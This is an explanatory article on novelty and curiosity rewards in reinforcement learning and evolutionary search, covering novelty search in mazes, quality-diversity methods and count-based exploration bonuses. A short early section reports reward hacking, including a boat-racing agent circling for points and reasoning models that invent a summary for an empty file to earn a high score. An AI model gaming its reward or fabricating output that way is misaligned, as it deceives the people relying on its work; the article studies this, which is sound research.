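# Novelty and curiosity rewards as a substitute for hand-written reward functions

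## What is a hand-written reward, and why replace it?

Many artificial agents learn by trial and error from a score. A person decides what the score measures, such as points in a video game or the distance a robot walks, and a learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to raise it. A score that a person defines to measure success at a particular task is called a task reward, or extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward is a score that the system computes from its own experience, without reference to a task. It may be high when the agent reaches a place it has never visited, when its predictions fail, or when it learns something from an observation. Some researchers propose using intrinsic rewards, in place of task rewards or alongside them, to steer agents and systems that generate text or images. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes an early forerunner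 of this idea, Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM, whose search followed rules of thumb for "interestingness".

### Learning from a score

Take a small robot in a maze. At each time step it is in some state (its position and heading, say), it takes an action (turn, drive forward), and it receives a number, the reward. The policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state together with the action taken there. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve the policy through trial and error so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Most methods weight later rewards less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from time t is

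r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

A hand-written task reward might give the robot 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, or a little for every step that brings it closer to the exit. The mathematics of reinforcement learning does not specify where the rewards come from, so, as Barto stresses, the same algorithms work equally well with an intrinsic reward. A person still has to write the formula for an intrinsic reward, but it refers to places visited or prediction errors rather than to the exit.

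Barto doubts that the two kinds of reward can be sharply separated in animals, and sees a continuum. Eating directly helps an animal survive, while play may help only later. But what an animal learns in play can be useful in many environments, so an animal that is also rewarded for playing may do better than one rewarded only for meeting basic needs. This is also some reason to expect general rewards to help machines that will face many tasks.

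Evolutionary search is another way to find a controller for the robot. The program runs each of a population of candidate controllers in the maze, scores each run with a fitness function, and makes new candidates by altering copies of the high scorers. The fitness function serves the same purpose as a task reward, except that it scores a whole run at once. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, used a population of 250 small neural networks. Each network took input from six distance sensors and a coarse compass pointing towards the exit, and had 400 time steps to get there. The fitness of a run was f = b − d, where d is the robot's distance from the exit when time runs out and b is a constant that keeps the score positive.

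A generative model produces text, images or code using patterns learned from examples. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or fragment of a word, and the reward is often a score for the finished answer. A world model predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. The maze robot's world model would predict the next sensor readings from the current ones and a command such as "drive forward". With a good world model, the robot can predict where a route leads before driving it.

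### Three troubles with task rewards

A task reward can give its highest score to behaviour its designer did not intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers used the game's score as a stand-in for finishing the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there instead of finishing. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but still scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

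The problem persists ten years later in far more capable systems. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which an unintended action earns a high score, such as inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty. Every frontier model they tested took such actions at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with further reinforcement learning for reasoning did so 32 to 170 percent more often. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, attributes it to the use of proxies, because the measures that developers can compute track only part of what they want.

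Other task rewards are correct but too rare to learn from. If the maze robot earns 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, the reward describes the task exactly, but every failed attempt scores the same. If the robot must turn the right way at twenty two-way forks and chooses at random, it reaches the exit about once in a million attempts. Many algorithms learn to predict the return, so they can credit a move that raises the predicted return before the robot reaches the exit, but they can't learn useful predictions until the robot has found the exit at least once. Mixing random actions into the policy is the standard way to explore, but *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes it as inadequate for rewards this sparse. Lehman and Stanley give the example of evolving a checkers player from scratch against a world-class opponent. All the early candidates lose completely, so the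 fitness function gives the slightly better ones no higher score.

Rewarding progress along the way, the obvious fix, can lead a search into dead ends. Lehman and Stanley's fitness function rewards robots for being close to the exit, and correctly gives the highest score to one that reaches it. But one of their mazes has blind alleys that run close to the exit behind a wall, while the true route first leads away from it. Robots in the alleys score well and fill the population, while robots that have started on the true route score badly and leave few descendants. Researchers call such a fitness function deceptive. In that maze, the search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, and a control version that picked parents at random succeeded in 4. The same fitness function led to a solution every time in an easier maze, so the problem is how well the score suits the maze, which a designer may not be able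 to judge in advance.

Rewards for progress can also cause the problem seen with the boat. DeepMind (2020) treats the CoastRunners targets as a reward of this type and notes that rewards added along the way can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that they equal the change in some fixed measure of the state. Leaving discounting aside, a robot that drives in a circle gains nothing from such a reward, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The boat, however, was rewarded for hitting the targets again on every lap. A reward for each metre gained towards the exit would be potential-based, but a search that followed it could still get stuck in a dead end.

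Curiosity and novelty rewards are one of several responses to the problems with hand-written rewards. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people for feedback on the agent's behaviour, and carrying over what counts as success from similar games. Designers can also arrange a series of graded tasks, though Lehman and Stanley object that this takes intimate knowledge of the domain and careful oversight. These other methods all try to convey the task better, while curiosity and novelty rewards leave it out of the score.

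### Curiosity and novelty search

In reinforcement learning, this idea goes back to Schmidhuber (1991), who defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model. One of his designs from that year rewarded the agent whenever its world model predicted badly. As the model learned, its errors and the reward shrank, and the agent moved on, which Schmidhuber compared to boredom. But the errors never shrink where the environment is random, so *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* instead rewarded improvement in the model's reliability, an early form of learning progress. In a simulated world of 100 states, where some reactions were random, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

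The evolutionary line began with Lehman and Stanley's novelty search. They replaced the fitness function with a score for how far each robot's final position was from those of other robots, past and present. Selection no longer depended on the exit, but the search still reached it in 39 of 40 runs in the deceptive maze.

Schmidhuber used an intrinsic reward to improve a world model and measured the model's error, whereas Lehman and Stanley used one to find the exit of a maze and counted the runs that reached it.

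### Three uses, and what would count as success

An intrinsic reward can be the agent's only reward, a bonus on top of a task reward, or a form of pretraining before anyone has chosen a task. Readers can easily mistake a claim about one use for a claim about another. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rightly separates exploration without any external reward from exploration by bonus. If a bonus helps the robot get out of the maze, the task reward was still guiding it, so the result doesn't show whether curiosity alone would have been enough.

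A strict test of whether novelty can replace a task reward needs an agent with no other reward. The best-known example is *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), in which agents learned from curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and three-dimensional mazes. Success in such a test has to mean something other than a high intrinsic reward. If the aim is competence, the experimenter can record a task score and hide it from the agent, such as how often a robot that seeks only new places reaches the exit, compared with one that moves at random. If the aim is knowledge, the fair measure is how well the agent predicts the outcomes of actions it has not yet tried.

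Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that an agent can earn more intrinsic reward while learning less. They describe a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, and keeping the display, which answers button presses with digits and random colours according to a rule the agent already knows. Rewards for surprise are highest for an agent that keeps the display, and so are rewards for rarely seen observations over a long enough run. But an agent that inspects the machine could have simulated everything the display would show, while an agent that keeps the display cannot settle whether the alarm will ring by waiting, since a silent alarm may always ring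 later. The proof applies to the policies that earn the most reward, and a learning algorithm may gather more evidence before it reaches them. Some intrinsic rewards do rank better exploration higher. Total information gain without discounting does so when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent rules none of them out beforehand.

As a bonus, the intrinsic reward enters a sum. In the notation of *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), the agent receives

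r = rᵉ + β rⁱ

at each step, where rᵉ is the task reward, rⁱ the intrinsic reward and β a weight that the designer chooses. Schmidhuber's algorithm of 1991 already had this form, with an optional external reward added to the curiosity term. The test is plain enough: for the same amount of experience, does the agent earn more task reward than it would with β set to zero? Sometimes it earns less. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a badly weighted bonus can distract the agent from its task, and the experiments in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) found that three common intrinsic rewards can slow learning where task rewards are plentiful. A bonus is therefore mainly a remedy for rarity.

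It also matters whether the bonus fades. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* lists transience as an advantage of novelty bonuses, since bonuses that fade tend not to change the final policy. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a bonus that persists changes the problem and may lead the agent away from the best solution. Both can be right, because a bonus for rarely visited places shrinks as visits add up, while a bonus for surprise does not shrink when the agent keeps seeing something random, unless the designer lowers β over time.

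In pretraining, the agent explores on intrinsic reward first and meets a task reward later. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) made this into a benchmark, *URLB*, with a reward-free phase followed by adaptation to twelve control tasks for simulated bodies. The eight methods they implemented made progress on the benchmark but did not solve it. A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported more solid results from agents that also learned a world model during the first phase. The agent need not accomplish anything while it explores. A maze robot that wandered for a week without finding the exit would still count as a success if it then needed fewer attempts than a robot starting from nothing to learn the way to any exit its owner named. A good result on a single task is weak evidence that pretraining works, because its purpose is to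 prepare the agent for tasks that nobody has specified. Exploration also takes resources, so pretraining is worthwhile only if enough later tasks benefit from it, or if experience without a task reward takes far fewer resources to collect.

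## Can a search that ignores its goal still reach it?

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search nearly always solved a maze in which a search that rewarded closeness to the exit nearly always failed. Later experiments repeated the result in other mazes, but also showed how much it depends on the space the search explores and on how a person chooses to describe behaviour.

### Deception

The fitness function f = b − d was deceptive in that maze because it gave higher scores to robots in blind alleys near the exit. Suppose one robot stops behind a wall 3 metres from the exit, while another starts along the true route and stops 12 metres from the exit. The robot behind the wall scores 9 points more, so its descendants take over the population. After that, no small change to any robot raises its score, and the search is stuck at a local optimum, which it can leave only by accepting lower scores.

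In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. They compare such a problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you must first push your fingers inwards, which looks like getting more stuck. They call such intermediate states stepping stones. A fitness function rewards the stepping stones reliably only if its author knows what they are, and Lehman and Stanley think this becomes less likely as goals become more ambitious. A drawback of their definition is that a designer may learn that a problem is deceptive only after a search has failed on it.

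Evolutionary computing already had remedies for dead ends. Many keep the population diverse, for instance by making similar candidates share their fitness. Lehman and Stanley evolved the neural networks in all their experiments with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations. NEAT includes fitness sharing, but their fitness-based search still got stuck.

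### How novelty search works

The designer first chooses a behaviour description, the features by which the search will compare two behaviours. In the maze, it is the position where the robot stands when time runs out, so two robots that reach the same corner by different routes count as doing the same thing. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Run each new robot in the maze and record its description.
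2. Find the k descriptions closest to it, among both the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were highly novel in their time.
3. Take the average distance to those k neighbours as the robot's novelty score, and add the robot to the archive if the score exceeds a threshold.
4. Let the highest scorers reproduce, with mutations.

In symbols, the novelty of a robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

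where μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour and dist is the distance between two descriptions.

Say that three earlier robots ended at (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1), and that k = 2. A robot that ends at (2,2) is 1 unit away from each of its two nearest neighbours, (1,2) and (2,1), so it scores 1. A robot that ends at (8,8) is √(7² + 6²) ≈ 9.2 units away from the same two neighbours, so it scores about 9.2. It would score 9.2 even if the exit were at (2,3). But once several of its descendants have also stopped near (8,8), that part of the maze is crowded too, and new robots score well only by ending up somewhere else. (Lehman and Stanley squared the distances in their maze, which would make these two scores 1 and 85.)

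After each run, the program checks whether the robot reached the exit and, if it did, stops the search. This check has no effect on which robots reproduce.

Lehman and Stanley argue that such a search need not wander for ever, because the number of distinguishable behaviours is much smaller than the practically unlimited number of possible networks. Many networks steer the robot into the same corner, and a closed maze has limited floor space. The archive also discourages the search from repeating earlier behaviours, and it need not be large. Novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs with an archive limited to 250 entries, where each new entry replaced the oldest.

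### Mazes and a walking robot

*Abandoning Objectives* compares novelty search with fitness-based search in two enclosed mazes, in a maze with part of its outer wall removed, and on a simulated two-legged robot. The enclosed-maze tests also included a control that picked parents at random. Each search in these tests could use up to 250,000 evaluations, where an evaluation is one run of one candidate.

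| Test | Runs per method | Novelty search | Fitness-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 | 40 solved, after 18,274 evaluations on average | 40 solved, after 56,334 | 21 solved |
| Hard maze | 40 | 39 solved, after 35,109 | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Hard maze, two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 solved | 2 solved | not run |
| Two-legged robot | 50 | walked 4.04 m on average | walked 2.88 m | not run |

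In the medium maze, the fitness function helped somewhat, since random selection did much worse, but novelty search needed only a third as many evaluations as fitness-based search. In the hard maze, the fitness function did no better than random selection. Novelty search did more than remove a misleading signal, because random selection removed that signal too.

The walking robot was a harder test. It had 15 simulated seconds to travel as far as it could, and its network's only two inputs registered whether each foot was touching the ground. Fitness was the squared distance from the start. Novelty search compared robots by the position of their centre of mass at every second, so falling over in a new way scored as well as walking in a new way. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search walked 6.8. About 80 percent of the novelty runs produced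 a gait with a repeating rhythm, while over 40 percent of the fitness runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because novelty search used the whole path and the fitness function used only its end point. Lehman and Stanley reply that a fitness function could not have used the path without favouring some particular style of walking. The higher of the two methods' average speeds was still slow, at about 27 centimetres a second.

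Opening the maze to the space outside took away most of novelty search's advantage. A robot could now leave the maze and earn a high novelty score by stopping somewhere new in the empty space, without learning to steer round a wall. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2, a difference that is not statistically significant. When novelty search fails, a designer therefore cannot assume that an ordinary fitness score will work.

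Other researchers have found the same pattern with lower success rates. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reran the comparison with 50 runs per method. Fitness-based search never solved either of the two harder mazes, while novelty search solved them in 23 and 14 runs. When the fitness function is not deceptive, novelty search can lose its advantage or even do worse than fitness-based search. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) cites earlier studies in which it did worse on such tasks. In the paper's own experiment, a group of robots had to gather in one place. Novelty search improved faster over roughly the first 40 generations, but its best final scores only matched those of fitness-based search, except with one of the behaviour descriptions, where they were significantly lower.

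### Do simple behaviours run out?

Lehman and Stanley also argue that a search for novelty will lead to complexity, because there are only so many simple ways to behave. A two-legged robot can fall forwards, backwards or sideways, but once the search has recorded these falls, only a robot that stays up for a while will score well. Eventually a robot has to walk to do anything new. They connect this with a contested view in biology, held by Stephen Jay Gould among others, that life became more complex by drifting away from a minimum level of complexity rather than because selection favoured it.

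The argument works only if the number of simple behaviours is limited, and in the maze without outer walls it is not. The argument also depends partly on NEAT, as Lehman and Stanley acknowledge. NEAT starts with small networks and enlarges them, so it tends to produce simple behaviours before complex ones under any reward.

Lehman and Stanley's measurements do not settle the matter either, because the experiments did not measure the complexity of behaviour directly. They counted the connections in each successful network, which is a poor guide to how complex its behaviour is. Networks from novelty search were about a third the size of those from fitness-based search, with 25 connections against 67 in the medium maze and 88 against 273 for the walking robot. Lehman and Stanley take this as a sign that novelty search climbs towards complexity more efficiently. They also concede that a maze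 search could go on forever producing robots that each stop a tiny distance from where any earlier one stopped, a kind of novelty that would interest nobody.

There is better evidence for the smaller claim that novelty search increases evolvability, meaning how varied the behaviour of a candidate's mutated offspring is. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) measured this in a toy problem, a hard maze and a simulated robotic arm. Novelty search increased evolvability throughout the search, while the other methods concentrated on part of the space. This is to be expected, because a parent whose offspring all behave alike soon stops producing novel ones. A population that varies readily has a better chance of finding something useful, but it need not become more complex.

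### Who decides what counts as different?

Novelty search users don't write a score for the task, but they still have to choose the behaviour description. This is the most serious objection to the idea that novelty search does without a goal. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, the description is a place, and so is the exit, so a search that tries to visit every place will find the exit. Their first paper on the method said that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain". *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls the description the most challenging aspect of novelty search.

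Lehman and Stanley tested how carefully the description of a robot's behaviour has to be chosen. In the hard maze, recording the robot's position 200 times during a run, which gives 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search. Neither did rounding the final position to a moderately coarse grid. With a grid of only 16 squares, the search still succeeded but took about three times as many evaluations. Describing each robot by its fitness worked worst. Robots at the same distance from the exit then counted as identical even when they were on opposite sides of the maze, and the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Lehman and Stanley conclude that treating different behaviours as the same does harm when it hides stepping stones.

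Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, made the objection more precise. In one experiment, each candidate was a set of four points on a grid of about 100 by 100 cells. All the points started in one corner, and the goal was to move one particular point to the opposite corner, so the other three were irrelevant. When the behavior description included only the relevant point, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. When it included all four, 29 of 70 runs had failed after two million evaluations.

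They then folded the grid in two ways, treating each cell as identical to its mirror image. Folding along the diagonal from start to goal paired cells that were equally likely to lead to the goal, and the average number of evaluations fell to 27,427. Folding along the other diagonal paired the start with the goal, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. Both folds reduced the number of distinguishable behaviours equally, so the difference in results came from which cells they merged.

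Kistemaker and Whiteson therefore propose that a good description should treat two candidates as alike when their descendants are likely to reach similar levels of fitness. Nobody can calculate this for a realistic problem, and anyone who could would already know every candidate's fitness and not need to search. They conclude that finding a good description may be as hard as solving the original problem.

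Novelty search needs less knowledge than a good fitness function. The designer has to know which features matter to success, but not how they matter. In a maze, it is enough to know that position is important. A deceptive fitness function also uses position, but it fails because it adds a wrong assumption about which positions are promising.

Even this smaller amount of knowledge can be hard to get. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared a description that recorded only the robot's final position with one that recorded eight positions along the way. The simpler description performed better in the medium maze, and there was no significant difference in the hard one. In a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors, the simpler description performed much worse, contrary to their prediction.

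### Putting quality back

Pure novelty search does not reward improving a behaviour it has already found. A robot that reaches the exit by a clumsy route gets the same description as one that reaches it neatly. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) adds that some push towards quality is necessary when the space is boundless or when the description is unrelated to the behaviour people want.

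The simplest remedy is to add the novelty score to the task score. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls this novelty-augmented optimisation, as distinct from pure novelty search, which leaves out the task score. But with a weighted sum, a robot in a dead end can still outscore a more novel robot on the route to the goal if its task score is high enough.

Quality-diversity methods deal with this by making candidates compete mainly with others that behave like them. The aim is a collection of varied, good solutions. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, dates from 2015. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses it to evolve training questions for language models, describes the procedure clearly. The designer divides the space of descriptions into cells, such as the squares of a grid laid over the maze, and places some starting candidates in them. The program picks a candidate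 from the archive, alters a copy, runs it and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. The copy takes the cell if the cell is empty or if the copy has higher fitness than the candidate there. In the example with the wall, the robot 12 metres from the exit keeps its cell however high the fitness of the robots behind the wall, because they occupy different cells.

In *Evolving A Diversity Of Creatures Through Novelty Search And Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved the bodies of virtual creatures together with their movements. They gave each creature one score for having an unusual body and another for outperforming the creatures whose bodies were most like its own. A slow but unusual creature could therefore survive alongside a fast one of a common type. A single run produced a wider range of working bodies than a run in which all the creatures competed with one another.

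A weaker way to ask for quality is to set a minimal criterion, a basic test that candidates must pass. Lehman and Stanley (2010), in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, gave a novelty score of zero to any candidate that failed the test and ranked the rest by novelty alone. In two maze experiments, this version found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or fitness-based search. The idea is modelled on natural evolution, where the criterion is to survive and make a copy of oneself (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016, *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*). The designer has to set the test low enough for some early candidates to pass, because otherwise every score is zero and the search has no guidance. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) also removes the need for a behaviour description or an archive, by evolving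 mazes together with the robots that must solve them.

Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, measured how much quality-diversity helps. They ran each method 20 times, with a million evaluations per run for the evolutionary methods. In a deceptive maze where a score of 0 means reaching the goal, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm finished with a median score of −12.1, while MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method, reached 0. In a larger maze with a four-legged robot, the ordinary algorithm scored −15.8 and a standard reinforcement learning method −15.9, against −3.8 for a version of MAP-Elites that also used reinforcement learning. The gap was smaller on two tasks where the robot only had to run fast, with that version beating reinforcement learning by about a third and a sixth in median score and results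 varying widely between runs. The experiment supports keeping varied candidates alongside a task score, but it did not include pure novelty search, so it did not test dropping the score.

The same recent experiments support the objection about descriptions. When the description was the robot's final position, MAP-Elites solved the first maze within 200,000 evaluations. It took about 900,000 with average readings from the robot's laser sensors, and it did not solve the maze with the share of time that the robot's bumpers touched a wall. A description that a neural network learned from the sensor data also worked, though more slowly than position. People still choose the description by hand in some recent systems. *LoongFlow* (2025), which evolves computer programs, sorts them by features such as length and number of branches.

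*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) proves that such an archive helps with one kind of problem, choosing k items out of n when each further item adds less value than it would have added to a smaller set. The archive has n + 1 cells, one for each possible size of set. If it already holds a good set of some size below k, the program picks that set with probability 1/(n + 1) and adds exactly the right item with probability at least 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. It therefore needs at most en(n + 1) attempts, on average, to find a good set that is one item larger. After k such steps, the set is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value. The smaller sets are the stepping stones, and the archive keeps them even though they are worth less than the larger ones. The proof relies on describing each set by its size, which suits this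 problem very well.

### "Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned"

Stanley and Lehman turned these findings into a general argument in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Its central claim, which also appears in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), is that for most ambitious objectives, measuring closeness to the goal does not show which steps lead there. The steps that lead to a great discovery seldom resemble it, so anyone who keeps only what looks like progress will discard them. Stanley and Lehman instead recommend collecting what is new and interesting and seeing where it leads. The claim does not cover modest goals, which are close enough for a score to guide the search.

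Part of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Woolley and Stanley later set some of these images as targets for an evolutionary search, which could not re-create them. The visitors had found the images without aiming for them, but they had used their own taste at every step, and novelty search has nothing comparable.

*Abandoning Objectives* ends by advising that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them". Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, reply that splitting an objective into parts may be enough. In a deceptive maze, they rewarded robots for progress towards the exit, but kept a separate total for each region of the maze instead of a single sum. To choose a parent, the program put the regions in random order, kept the robots that had done best in the first, then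 the best of those in the next, and so on until one remained. A robot with a poor overall score could therefore become a parent because it had done well in one out-of-the-way region.

The search with a single total got stuck, while the versions with several totals reached the exit faster than MAP-Elites. Splitting each run by time instead of by place worked about as well, so the method did not depend on knowing that position matters. These results were averages over only 10 runs in small test problems, and Lehman and Stanley pointed out in 2011 that splitting a goal can also make a problem harder. Still, the results suggest that the trouble in such mazes may come from combining everything into one number rather than from having a goal.

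*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) studied evolutionary searches in which a language model proposes the changes, and found that the average novelty of a model's proposals did not predict how good its final solutions were. Frequent small improvements strongly predicted it. The study compared models by how novel their proposals happened to be, so it does not show what a reward for novelty would have done. But the successful searches looked more like steady progress than long exploration of unpromising solutions. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes a middle position, describing the pursuit of fitness and the pursuit of novelty as complementary engines of evolution.

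People also disagree about whether the argument applies to agents that plan. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vendrov asked whether Lehman and Stanley's work implies that agents with stable, consistent goals will lose out to processes that pursue novelty. A commenter replied that the searches in their experiments cannot plan ahead. A fitness-based search rewards whatever is closest to the exit now, whereas an agent that can predict the results of its actions may move away from the exit to reach it. It may also explore unfamiliar places because what it learns there will help it later. Lehman and Stanley's experiments did not include such an agent.

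## How is the novelty of a state measured?

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search scores a maze robot once, by its position when time runs out. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward at every step, so each state it reaches needs a novelty score. The simplest score is a count of visits to the state. Most other scores approximate a count for agents that see images, because the same image rarely appears twice.

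### Counting visits

Suppose the maze robot keeps a tally N of its visits to each square of the floor. Each visit earns a bonus of

β / √N

where β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns β, the fourth β/2 and the hundredth β/10. The robot learns to raise its return, which includes later bonuses, so it will cross familiar squares to reach unfamiliar ones.

The bonus uses a square root because when the robot estimates an average from N samples, its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore tracks how wrong the robot may still be about a square. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) builds on Strehl and Littman's 2008 algorithm, which adds this bonus to the estimated task reward. Strehl and Littman's algorithm has a guaranteed limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. A bonus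 of β/N would shrink faster, to β/100 at the hundredth visit, and Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that bonuses that shrink this fast cannot carry such a guarantee.

Counting visits works for squares on a floor plan but not for images. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels, and each can take 128 colours. In the game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Even when the chicken has reached the far side many times, the cars are in different places each time, so the exact picture is almost always new. If every frame has a count of zero, all frames earn the same novelty bonus, and the bonus can't guide the agent.

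### Pseudo-counts from a density model

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a density model, which learns from the frames seen so far how probable each possible frame is. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives to a frame x, and ρ′ the probability it gives to x after training on x once more. A familiar frame changes the model very little, while an unfamiliar one changes it a lot. To turn this change into a count, they imagined that the model had seen x N̂ times among n̂ frames in total, which requires

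ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count

N̂ = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the model simply records frequencies and x was 2 of the first 100 frames, its probability goes from 2/100 to 3/101 and the formula returns exactly 2. A model that generalises can also give a sensible count to a frame it has never seen. If it starts at 0.02, because similar frames were common, and rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. A rise to 0.03 would give about 1.9. (Real frames have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.)

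Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway with a chicken that alternately waited for 250,000 frames and walked upwards for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero the first time, then grew roughly in line with the true count. It correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, since the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. However, the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between the two positions' pseudo-counts didn't match the true ratio. They are still good enough to rank states by familiarity, which is most of what a novelty bonus requires.

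The same paper connects counts to information gain. For a broad class of density models, the information a frame gives about which model is right is at most 1/√N̂. A pseudo-count bonus therefore encourages at least as much exploration as a reward for that information. But this information is about which frames tend to occur, and an agent can learn that without learning what its actions do.

The density model must never lower the probability of a frame it has just seen, or the pseudo-count turns negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which used a neural network as the density model, adds that the model must learn more slowly over time. If it keeps making large adjustments, ρ′ − ρ stays large and old frames still look new.

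Researchers still use count bonuses, including outside video games. *Count Counts* (2025) applies one to language models that learn to reason. It adds up the uncertainty along an entire answer before taking the square root, so an answer with H equally uncertain steps earns a bonus proportional to √H. It then filters and scales the bonus to keep it from outweighing the reward for a correct answer. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses pseudo-counts to identify actions to avoid. Its agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot test actions itself, so it should avoid those with low pseudo-counts. The method counts labels from a learned code because a uniform grid over many dimensions has too many cells and often puts neighbouring data in different ones.

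### Distance to the nearest neighbours

An agent can also measure a state's novelty by its distance from other states it has visited, rather than by counts. The aim is usually to maximise the entropy of the visited states, which is highest when the agent spreads its visits evenly. If a state's nearest neighbours are far away, the agent has rarely visited that region, so going there makes the spread more even.

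One such method is APT, from *Behavior From the Void* (2021). A neural network f first reduces each observation to a short list of m numbers, h = f(s). As *APS* (2021) sets it out, the reward for reaching a state with features h is

r = log(1 + (1/k) [‖h − h₁‖ᵐ + … + ‖h − hₖ‖ᵐ])

where h₁ to hₖ are its k nearest neighbours. Apart from the logarithm and the exponent, this is Lehman and Stanley's novelty score, computed at every step. In the earlier maze example, with two coordinates and k = 2, the robot at (2,2) would earn log 2 ≈ 0.7 and the robot at (8,8) would earn log 86 ≈ 4.5. The logarithm stops a few very remote states from swamping the rest.

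APT trains its network f while the agent explores. RE3, the method of *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021), keeps the network's random starting values throughout. Similar images still tend to produce similar outputs, and this was enough to improve exploration on widely used benchmarks. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found RE3 more efficient than other exploration methods on simulated walking tasks, but warned that maximising this kind of entropy can leave some states almost unvisited.

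### Copying a random network

Random network distillation also uses an untrained network. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave a network f random weights and froze it. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce the outputs of f on the frames that the agent sees. The bonus for a frame x is the error that remains:

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The outputs of f have no meaning in themselves and serve only as targets that f̂ learns to predict. After training on thousands of frames from one room, f̂ has a small error on frames from that room and a large error on a frame from a new room. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained f̂ mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

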